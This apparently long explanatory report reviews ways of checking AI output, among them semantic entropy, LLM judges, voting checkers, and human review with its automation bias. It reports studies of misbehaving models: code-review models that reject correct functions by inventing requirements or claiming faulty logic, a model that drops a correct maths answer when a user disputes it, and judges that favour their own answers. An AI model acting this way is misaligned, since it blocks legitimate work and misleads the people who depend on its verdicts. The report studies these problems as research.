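The museum answers give 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.30. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 3.32. Comparing only the wording would give 3.32 here, although six of the answers agree. The user sets a threshold, perhaps 1, and treats any answer with a score above it as doubtful. The original method also weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but counting is simpler and works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

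Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. Ten samples require up to 45 comparisons between answers, though a small model can do them with little compute.

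### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers gave a fire as the reason the museum closed, even if the real reason was a flood. Agreement among samples shows that the model isn't guessing, but the model may have learned something false.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to choose a drug for a pregnant woman whose symptoms suggest Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its choice when the researchers reordered the options. Llama3-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, chose tetracycline every time, despite the drug's known risks in pregnancy. Both models got the question wrong, but asking again would have exposed only Llama3-8B's error, because its answer kept changing.

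Across a larger set of medical questions, switching between equivalent prompts barely changed a model's accuracy but changed its answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the errors were mostly stable. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the usual detection methods find inconsistency rather than incorrectness. Checking for consistency should therefore work better on obscure details, where a model guesses, than on widely repeated myths.

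Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. "Repeated error" is a less confusing name, because the voting method is also called self-consistency. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Method | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, repeated errors |
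|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same probe plus a second model's internal state | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy was bound to miss repeated errors, because by definition they have an entropy of about 0. It can even do worse than chance at telling them from right answers, since some right answers vary a little. More worryingly, as models in the Qwen and Llama families got larger, varying errors became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. If this pattern continues, asking again will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

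The largest model in that comparison had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024. Ganesh and colleagues also tested mostly small, older models. The share of repeated errors in a current leading model could be quite different, particularly if it declines to answer questions it would otherwise guess at.

A probe is a small program trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the numbers inside a model as it processes the text. It adds very little computation per answer, while semantic entropy needs 15 extra samples. But somebody has to collect labelled answers to train the probe, and it needs access to the model's internals, which companies selling chatbots rarely give their customers. The probe in the table was trained on trivia questions. One trained on other science questions did better on repeated errors, at 0.79, so a probe may lose accuracy on new subjects.

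Adding a second model helped because different models often repeat different errors, and the second model only has to read the answer rather than write its own. Even a much smaller model was useful. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the score on repeated errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879.

### Asking for a verdict

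A user can ask a model to judge a single answer, without comparing several. In self-critique, that model is the one that wrote the answer. In Tan and colleagues' tests, self-critique did worse than semantic entropy on errors that varied between answers but better on errors that the model repeated, where it scored between 0.53 and 0.75. It takes much less compute than semantic entropy because the model reads one answer and returns one word.

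The wording of the request matters a great deal. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, asked GPT-4o-mini for the positive value of *p* for which the two roots of *x*² + *px* + 12 = 0 differ by exactly 1. The answer is 7, and the model got it right almost every time. When they then told it they were fairly sure the answer was 5 and asked it to reconsider, it gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. They had searched for a problem that showed this effect, so 62% isn't a typical rate, but the result shows that a model can abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it.

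They then gave the same model only the problem and the final answer, in a new conversation, and asked whether the answer was right. It approved 73% of the right answers (a false-alarm rate of 27%) and 21% of the wrong ones (a detection rate of 79%). Each verdict cost 0.29 times as much as an answer. Leaving out the earlier conversation keeps the user's opinion from influencing the verdict.

### Correct code that models reject

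Jin and Chen found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026) that models judging code often reject correct functions. They gave five models a description of a short Python function and either a correct or a faulty version of it, and asked whether the code met the description. The models could not run any code. In one condition they answered only yes or no, and in another they also had to explain any "no" and supply a corrected version. The figures below come from HumanEval, with 164 correct functions and 164 faulty ones.

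| Model | Detection rate, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Detection rate, with explanation and fix | False alarms, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 26.2% | 100% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% | 26.2% | 99.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% | 25.6% | 94.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% | 35.9% | 95.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 57.3% | 93.9% | 84.1% |

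When asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, GPT-4o caught four more bugs but also rejected 77 more correct functions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results changed much less. Half the functions in the test were faulty, so the test understates how much false alarms matter when bugs are rarer. If only 5% of the functions were faulty, about one in six of those Claude rejected in the verdict-only condition would have a bug.

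On MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, Claude rejected 58.5% of the correct functions even when it gave only a verdict. MBPP describes most tasks in a single sentence, which probably makes it easier for the model to assume requirements that the task doesn't state.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. Another 14.1% invented a requirement, 13.2% alleged an error at a boundary, and 11.7% misread the description. Complaints about style were rare. A rejection that names a failing input takes seconds to confirm, so it makes sense to ask the model for such an input and run the code on it. Jin and Chen similarly propose running the original code and the model's suggested fix on the same tests to see whether the fix changes anything that matters.

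These models date from 2024 and 2025, and review agents that can read a whole project and run its tests have more information to work with. A strict prompt may still be appropriate where a missed bug would cause serious harm. For routine code, though, a programmer who acted on every rejection would spend much of the day changing functions that already worked.

### Do models favour their own answers?

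Conversely, a model may rate its own work too highly. If so, it may recommend the wrong draft when a user asks it to choose between its own and a colleague's.

A model that scores its own answer highly isn't always biased, because the answer may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, controlled for this by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models did, including models whose answers seldom came first. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken the effect. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names gives little protection. Models also favored answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different developer.

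*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reached a different conclusion with ten models. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 rated its own text higher than other text (an average of 5.78 versus 4.92), as did Claude Opus 4.7 (4.01 versus 3.50), while Grok 4.3 rated its own text lower (3.68 versus 4.35). The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences, but labels saying whose text it was shifted the scores.

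The two studies controlled for different things, and an outside panel is also an imperfect measure of quality. A useful test would compare how often a model approves its own wrong answers with how often it approves equally wrong answers from others. Better models may not solve the problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

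### Choosing the number of votes

A single verdict from a model depends partly on chance, so a majority vote among several should be more reliable. If three copies of GPT-4o-mini judge the maths answer above and their mistakes are independent, taking the majority verdict raises the detection rate from 79% to 89% and lowers the false-alarm rate from 27% to 18%. The three verdicts together cost less than one answer.

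Watts and Sokol turn this into a procedure they call repeated checking with regeneration. A model writes an answer and *n* checkers vote on it separately. If at least *k* approve, the user receives the answer. Otherwise the model writes a new one and the checkers vote again, until an answer passes.

Let *b* be the share of answers that are wrong at the start, *c* the cost of one vote relative to one answer, and *a* the chance that a single checker approves. The chance that an answer passes is

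*P*(*a*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *a*^*i* (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *i*), summed over *i* from *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* checkers from *n*. Let *P*_wrong and *P*_right be the values for wrong and right answers. Then

share that pass, *S* = *bP*_wrong + (1 − *b*)*P*_right

failure rate = *bP*_wrong / *S*

cost = (1 + *nc*) / *S*

Of 100 answers to the disputed maths problem, 62 are wrong and 38 are right. One checker passes about 13 of the wrong answers and 28 of the right ones, so 32% of the roughly 41 answers that pass are wrong. Because the other answers are thrown away, each delivered answer costs 3.2 times as much as an unchecked one.

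A program can try every combination of *n* and *k* and pick the cheapest that meets a target. With the rates measured on the maths problem, the formulas give these choices:

| Target failure rate | Votes | Approvals needed | Expected failure rate | Cost, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 62% | 1.0 |
| Under 20% | 3 | 2 | 17.9% | 5.0 |
| Under 10% | 4 | 3 | 6.4% | 7.6 |
| Under 5% | 6 | 4 | 3.7% | 8.8 |
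| Under 1% | 9 | 6 | 0.7% | 12.0 |

Majority voting would probably have failed here because most of the initial answers were wrong. Repeated checking can still work, as long as the checkers approve right answers more often than wrong ones.

The table is optimistic because it treats all wrong answers alike, when in practice the more convincing ones get through. Watts and Sokol give a second estimate that uses a separate approval rate for each sampled answer. Cutting the failure rate tenfold requires about 3.8 more answers under the simple estimate and about 9.9 more under the second.

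Watts and Sokol tested the procedure with six votes per answer. The model wrote 2,405 answers before 1,000 had passed. Of those 1,000, 15.6% were wrong, down from 62%, and each accepted answer cost 6.61 times as much as a single answer. Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but their formulas produce their predicted failure rate of 15.5% only with a threshold of three, so the test probably used three. Ending the voting on each answer as soon as the result was certain would have reduced the cost.

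A failure rate of one in a trillion would also be possible under both estimates, at about 50 times the cost of one answer under the simple estimate and 109 times under the second. Those figures come from extrapolating from 100 answers to a single maths problem. A sample that small can easily miss a rare wrong answer that checkers tend to approve.

The mathematical guarantee requires the answer that checkers approve most often, among all those the model might write, to be right. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this. The condition would fail if the checkers had learned the same falsehood as the model. Suppose checkers approved the wrong maths answers 90% of the time and the right ones 73%. Requiring six approvals from nine votes would then raise the failure rate from 62% to 67%, and requiring all nine would raise it to 92%.

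## Expert review of text and advice

When a model and the models checking it have learned the same falsehood, asking more models won't expose it. A doctor or lawyer may catch it because they have other sources of knowledge. Many people think nobody should rely on important text until such an expert has read it. A competent reader also knows what the text is for, so they can notice when it is accurate but unhelpful. For example, a tenant may want to know how to leave a lease early, and an AI-written summary of the lease can omit this even if every sentence in it is accurate.

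An expert may also notice what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI reviewers on them. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. Litvak tested only AI systems, so the result doesn't show that a person would have done better. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeals court, argues that finding a missing legal authority means redoing the research. An expert who already knows the leading cases has less of that research to redo.

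Finally, a person can take responsibility for the result. In 2026, New York's courts issued a model rule for judges to adopt. The rule requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to "carefully review" it, and their signature certifies that they did. Williams objects that a signature shows only that a review took place, not that it caught the errors, because nobody has measured how often lawyers catch each kind. A lawyer at one firm filed hallucinated material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

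### What a review costs in time

An expert can read everything, follow a checklist, read only a sample, or compare verdicts with a second reader. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) gives timings from a Los Angeles court that reviews debt collectors' requests for judgment against people who haven't responded to the lawsuit. The files average about 55 pages. Court attorneys spend around four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements, while trained law students following detailed written guidelines took 14.1 minutes. The last two rows below are calculated from the students' time.

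| Method | Reader's time per file |
|---|---|
| Court attorneys' usual review | 4 minutes |
| One reader with detailed guidelines | 14 minutes |
| Two independent readers with guidelines | 28 minutes, plus time to settle disagreements |
| One reader with guidelines, one file in ten | 1.4 minutes on average |

Although these files weren't written by AI, they show how much a hurried reader can miss. In a random sample of 92 requests, all of which the court had granted, the researchers found six that it should have rejected outright.

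Sampling takes little effort, but it leaves most errors in place and can falsely reassure reviewers. If 1.5% of documents contain a serious error, nearly half of all random samples of 50 will include none of those documents. Williams adds that a lawyer can't tell from statistics about a collection of documents whether the one about to be filed is sound.

Reviewers also have to fix the errors they find. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians edited nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before sending them and didn't consistently save time.

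### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and to overlook problems it didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the resulting mistakes errors of commission and errors of omission, respectively. A lawyer makes an error of commission by accepting an invented case, and an error of omission by forgetting to check a filing deadline because the AI summary didn't mention it. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced both kinds of error to limited attention.

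*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues which showed that the effect can be very large. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
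|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers simulated the product and made it wrong on 30% of the later cases, so the figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

### Experiments in medicine, law and office work

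*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors chose the right main diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

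The 76.1% presumably includes the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three. That figure may still overstate how well they caught errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts resisted bad advice more often. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side on whether the figure was above 25%. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The 38 harmful changes make up about 7% of all assessments, but many of the others involved no wrong advice to resist. Time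 pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

Worledge and colleagues got a more encouraging result in law. They gave 66 law students debt files to review, and half of the students had an AI assistant that judged each requirement and quoted the evidence. None of the assistant's mistakes were planted. The published rates imply that students working alone caught about 67 of 89 defects (75%) and raised about 144 false alarms. Students with the assistant caught about 75 (84%), raised about 76 false alarms, and worked 26% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted an error on a file that students working alone had judged correctly. All the students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per file, so the results may not apply to court staff who have four minutes per file.

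Office workers can do worse with AI when a task looks suitable for it but isn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which consultants using AI worked 25.1% faster on tasks that suited it. On a task just beyond the AI's ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than consultants without it.

People without expertise may be easier to mislead. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others. People who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures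 include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Some of this automation bias may occur because participants have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing realistic tasks, and the other studies that used experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias.

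People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification and then saw an AI's recommendation. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The cadets accepted incorrect advice less often than the public, but their training didn't seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice.

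### Are people and AI better together?

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who pooled 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The effect size *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, with a small correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while people working with AI did better at creating content. Approving or rejecting a model's answer is a decision, so the result for decision tasks is more relevant to review.

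Most of those experiments used older AI that sorted items into categories rather than writing text. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same researchers, covers only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). If results follow a bell curve, the average combination would do better than about 70% of people working alone, but only 36% of results from the stronger party.

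The second figure comes from just 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between studies, and people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

A reviewer can make output worse by changing answers that were already right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A reviewer fixes 30 of them but also replaces 4% of the 950 right answers with wrong ones, which adds 38 errors. The total rises from 50 to 58. In this example, review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about 3.2% of the right answers. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more right answers that they could spoil.

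This suggests that a reviewer should have a specific reason, such as a contradicting source, before overruling a model that is usually right. It doesn't mean that the stronger party should work alone, because people often don't know in advance which is stronger, and an average score gives no extra weight to a rare error that could kill a patient.

### Remedies for overtrust

General training seems a weak remedy, since the Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of it. A warning attached to a particular answer may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, six cases and planted errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw a traffic-light rating for each recommendation and ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average than the others,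 although the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The trial tested both warnings together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light averaged ratings from three other models, so an error that all three failed to detect could get a green light. A doctor might then trust that error more than if it had no rating.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) tested AI highlighting of legal complaints with 206 law students. According to Worledge and colleagues' summary of the result, the highlights cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The highlights marked relevant passages rather than doubtful ones. Highlighting doubtful passages could direct attention to errors, but it could also encourage people to skip everything unmarked.

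Showing sources works best when checking them is much easier than doing the task. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase overtrust but reduce it when people can verify the output easily. The law students' assistant made its output easy to verify, because each quotation linked to a page in the file. However, Worledge and colleagues didn't test the same assistant without quotations, so their experiment can't show how much the quotations helped.

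The format of a model's explanation also affects how accurately experts judge its advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a 2026 study, found that radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses when given step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Forming an answer before seeing the model's also reduces overtrust, according to the earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. It gives the reader something to compare with the model's answer. The pathologists worked this way and still abandoned 38 correct judgements, so the protection is incomplete. Answering first takes nearly as long as doing the work without AI, unless the reader does it only for the few points that matter most.

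Shaw and Nave found that participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they earned a bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right, compared with 20.0% without the bonus or feedback. The combination also led them to accept slightly more of its right answers. Reviewers at work seldom get such quick feedback, but a manager could include documents with known errors in their work and tell them which errors they missed.

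### When experts disagree

If two experts give opposite verdicts on the same factual question, at least one is wrong. Raw agreement can hide how often this happens, because two people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Trained law students agreed 92% of the time on whether the evidence in the debt files supported the amount owed. Nearly all files met that requirement, so the students would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84), or 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the five requirements on which the students found any defects.

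These readers had detailed guidelines and mostly factual questions. Agreement tends to be lower when a question calls for more judgement. It was only 0.39 among the experts who judged whether news claims were factual. Even with these advantages, the students disagreed about the amount owed in 8% of files, while only about 7% of the reviews in the later experiment involved a real defect of that kind. A single reader's verdict would be an unreliable way to find such a rare problem.

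Readers can agree and still be wrong. Referees at leading conferences have agreed to accept papers with fabricated references. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes invented cases that neither the lawyer who filed them nor the trial court caught. The court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later threw out. The lawyer and the court may each have assumed that someone else had looked the cases up.

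Worledge and colleagues dealt with disagreement by having three people read every file separately and taking the majority verdict. At 14.1 minutes per reading, this takes about 42 minutes per file, roughly ten times as long as the court's own attorneys take.

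## What human code review finds and what it costs

In a code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Tests cover only the inputs somebody chose, but a reader can work out what the code does for any input, including ones the author never considered. A reader can also see that the code is needlessly complicated or solves the wrong problem. Code review is much older than language models, and almost all the evidence below comes from reviews of code written by people.

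### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure that IBM had tried on large systems. An inspection usually involves four people: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, who should come from an unrelated project.

Each member of the inspection team first studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour for systems software such as part of an operating system. The team then meets, and one member explains the code aloud at about 150 lines an hour, covering every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error, but the group does not stop to work out a solution. Afterwards the author fixes the errors and the moderator confirms every fix. If more than 5% of the material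 has changed, the team inspects all of it again. Work cannot pass to the next stage until the author has fixed every known error.

At the insurance company Aetna, two programmers wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 lines, and groups of three to five people inspected its design and code. The inspections caught 82% of all the errors found up to six months after the program went into use. The project took 46.5 person-days, including meetings, while the company's estimating software had predicted 62. This was only one small project, though, and the 82% leaves out errors nobody had noticed by then. Fagan also reports that inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in walk-throughs, a less formal kind of group review.

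Finding a time for four people to meet slows down a traditional code inspection. Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* cites an earlier finding that scheduling wasted 20% of the time an inspection took from start to finish. Most teams now use a lighter method. Thompson (2017), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, credits its popularity to GitHub, a website for sharing code, and its pull requests. In a pull request, an author submits a proposed change for approval before it is merged into the shared code.

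Microsoft's review tool, CodeFlow, works similarly. The author selects the changed files, writes a short description and picks the reviewers, who get an email. Each reviewer opens the files when it suits them, sees the changed lines highlighted, and comments on particular lines. The author replies or revises the code, and the reviewer eventually signs off.

Reviewers don't have to prepare, read at a set speed or explain every branch. A team can configure its tools to require approval for every change, but one approval is often enough, and it doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code.

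### Reading by stepwise abstraction

Fagan's procedure specifies who meets and when they may stop, but not how each person should read. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, argues that people often confuse review methods with reading techniques, and adopt a method without learning a technique. Stepwise abstraction is one such technique. The reader summarises the smallest pieces of code, combines the summaries until one sentence describes the whole function, and only then compares that sentence with the specification of what the function should do.

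The function below is a Python version of one that Basili and Selby gave to programmers in an experiment (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985). According to its specification, it should return the first item of a list, or 0 if the list is empty.

```python
def first(items, length):
    if length <= 1:
        result = 0
    else:
        result = items[0]
    return result
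```

1. The reader starts with the two innermost lines. One means "the answer is 0" and the other "the answer is the first item".
2. Adding the condition gives "the answer is 0 if the list has at most one item, and otherwise the first item".
3. The specification allows 0 as a special answer only for an empty list. The two descriptions disagree about a list with exactly one item, so the condition should be `length < 1`.

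A reviewer who finds a bug by reading the code doesn't have to choose a test input and knows which line to fix. A tester who notices a wrong answer still has to find the line.

Loops take more thought to review. The same program had a function meant to reverse a list. It copied the last item over the first, the second-last over the second, and so on to the middle. A reader would summarise this as "the first half becomes a mirror image of the second half, and the second half stays the same". That isn't a reversal, because 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 4, 3, 3, 4.

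### Reading against testing

Basili and Selby compared stepwise abstraction with two kinds of testing. Their participants were 32 professional programmers from NASA and a contractor, with an average of ten years' experience, and 42 university students in two groups. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total. The original programmers made most of these, and the researchers planted the rest. Each participant worked on three programs, using a different method on each.

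Readers had the specification and the code but could not run the program. Functional testers had the specification and could run the program but not see its code. They chose inputs that included boundary cases. Structural testers saw the code and wrote tests to run every line, then received the specification to check the outputs.

The table gives the average number of faults each person found per program, with faults per hour in brackets.

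| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.09 (3.3) | 4.47 (1.8) | 3.25 (1.8) |
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 (1.9) | 4.45 (1.6) | 3.28 (1.4) |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 (0.6) | 3.77 (1.2) | 3.08 (1.2) |

Professionals found more faults by reading code than by testing it, and found them almost twice as fast, though much of the gain in speed came from the list program. In the larger of the two student groups, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and both beat structural testing. In the smaller group, none of the differences was statistically significant. The programs had no comments, which probably made reading less effective.

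The methods also tended to find different faults. Averaged over all participants, readers found about 47% of interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Functional testers found 31% of these and structural testers 25%. Functional testers did best on control faults, in which the program takes the wrong path. They found 67%, compared with 43% for readers and 49% for structural testers. Basili and Selby acknowledge that another analyst might have sorted the faults differently. For example, they classed the wrong condition in `first` as an interface fault.

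According to Basili, readers correctly believed they had found about half of the faults, while functional testers wrongly believed they had found nearly all of them. More than 90% of the participants still thought afterwards that functional testing had worked best. Testers probably find a long run of correct outputs reassuring, and readers probably remember which parts of the code were hard to follow. Testers also reported only about 70% of the faults that were visible in their own tests' output.

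### When reading did less well

After the experiment, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which worked with Basili's group, made reading part of its normal process. To the group's surprise, this had very little effect on the number of defects. One possible explanation was that people read less carefully because they expected testing to make up for their mistakes. In a further experiment that supported this explanation, developers who could not test their code read it more effectively than those who knew they could test it later. Basili doesn't give the size of the difference. The effect resembles automation bias, in that people are less careful when they believe something else will catch the error.

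The laboratory then tried a method called Cleanroom, in which developers read their code but leave all testing to a separate team. On a 40,000-line system, the developers spent about half their coding time reading, compared with the usual 10%. The failure rate in testing fell by 25%. Two developers read all the code, but only 26% of the faults were found by both, so Basili concluded they were not applying the technique as well as they should. A later Cleanroom project, four times as large, was less successful, partly because a contractor ran it off site with less support.

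Experiments with students have since found that testing catches more faults than code reading. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues describe an experiment they ran eight times at four universities. Six of the runs included reading by stepwise abstraction. The two testing methods exposed 79% and 78% of the faults on average, while readers reported 47%.

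Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Juristo and colleagues credited testers for writing a test that made a fault visible, whether or not they noticed the fault, but credited readers only for faults they reported. If testers notice 70% of visible faults, as they did in the earlier experiment, the 79% falls to about 55%. Reading would still come last, but by a much smaller margin.

The students' inexperience may account for some of the rest. Reading did almost as well as testing on one of the three programs and much worse on the other two, and the researchers could not explain why. They recommend combining reading with testing. Basili and Selby's results support this, since even their professional readers missed many of the control faults that functional testers caught.

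### Security flaws

A security flaw is easy to miss because the code usually works properly for honest users. In one experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of them may have been quicker to flag anything suspicious, which raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

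In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Of them, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers planted one of two flaws in the change, both caused by failing to check what the user enters. One was SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the program passes to its database as part of a command. The other let an employee buy a negative number of days off and receive money instead of paying.

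After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

SQL injection is a standard topic in security textbooks, and many reviewers said they recognised it from experience. Spotting the other flaw required them to imagine what a dishonest employee might type. Reviewers who missed a flaw often said they had been looking at other aspects of the code. The researchers also planted an ordinary bug, which about half of all participants found, but finding it had no clear connection with finding the vulnerability.

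After the warning, 20 of the 80 people who had missed the flaw found it. No comparison group reread the code without a warning, so a second look alone may have been enough for some of them. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 reviewers different instructions before they started. Reviewers asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the code, made no significant further difference.

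The eightfold figure may overstate the practical effect because it is probably a ratio of odds, meaning the number of reviewers who found a flaw divided by the number who missed it. In the earlier experiment, 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection at first and 21% found the other flaw. That is a threefold difference, but the paper reports it as "seven times more likely" because it compares odds. Even so, a one-line instruction takes almost no effort to add.

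Few reviewers seem to think of security unless told to. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners which issues they focused on in reviews, and only nine mentioned security. When later asked about security, 111 claimed that they always considered it.

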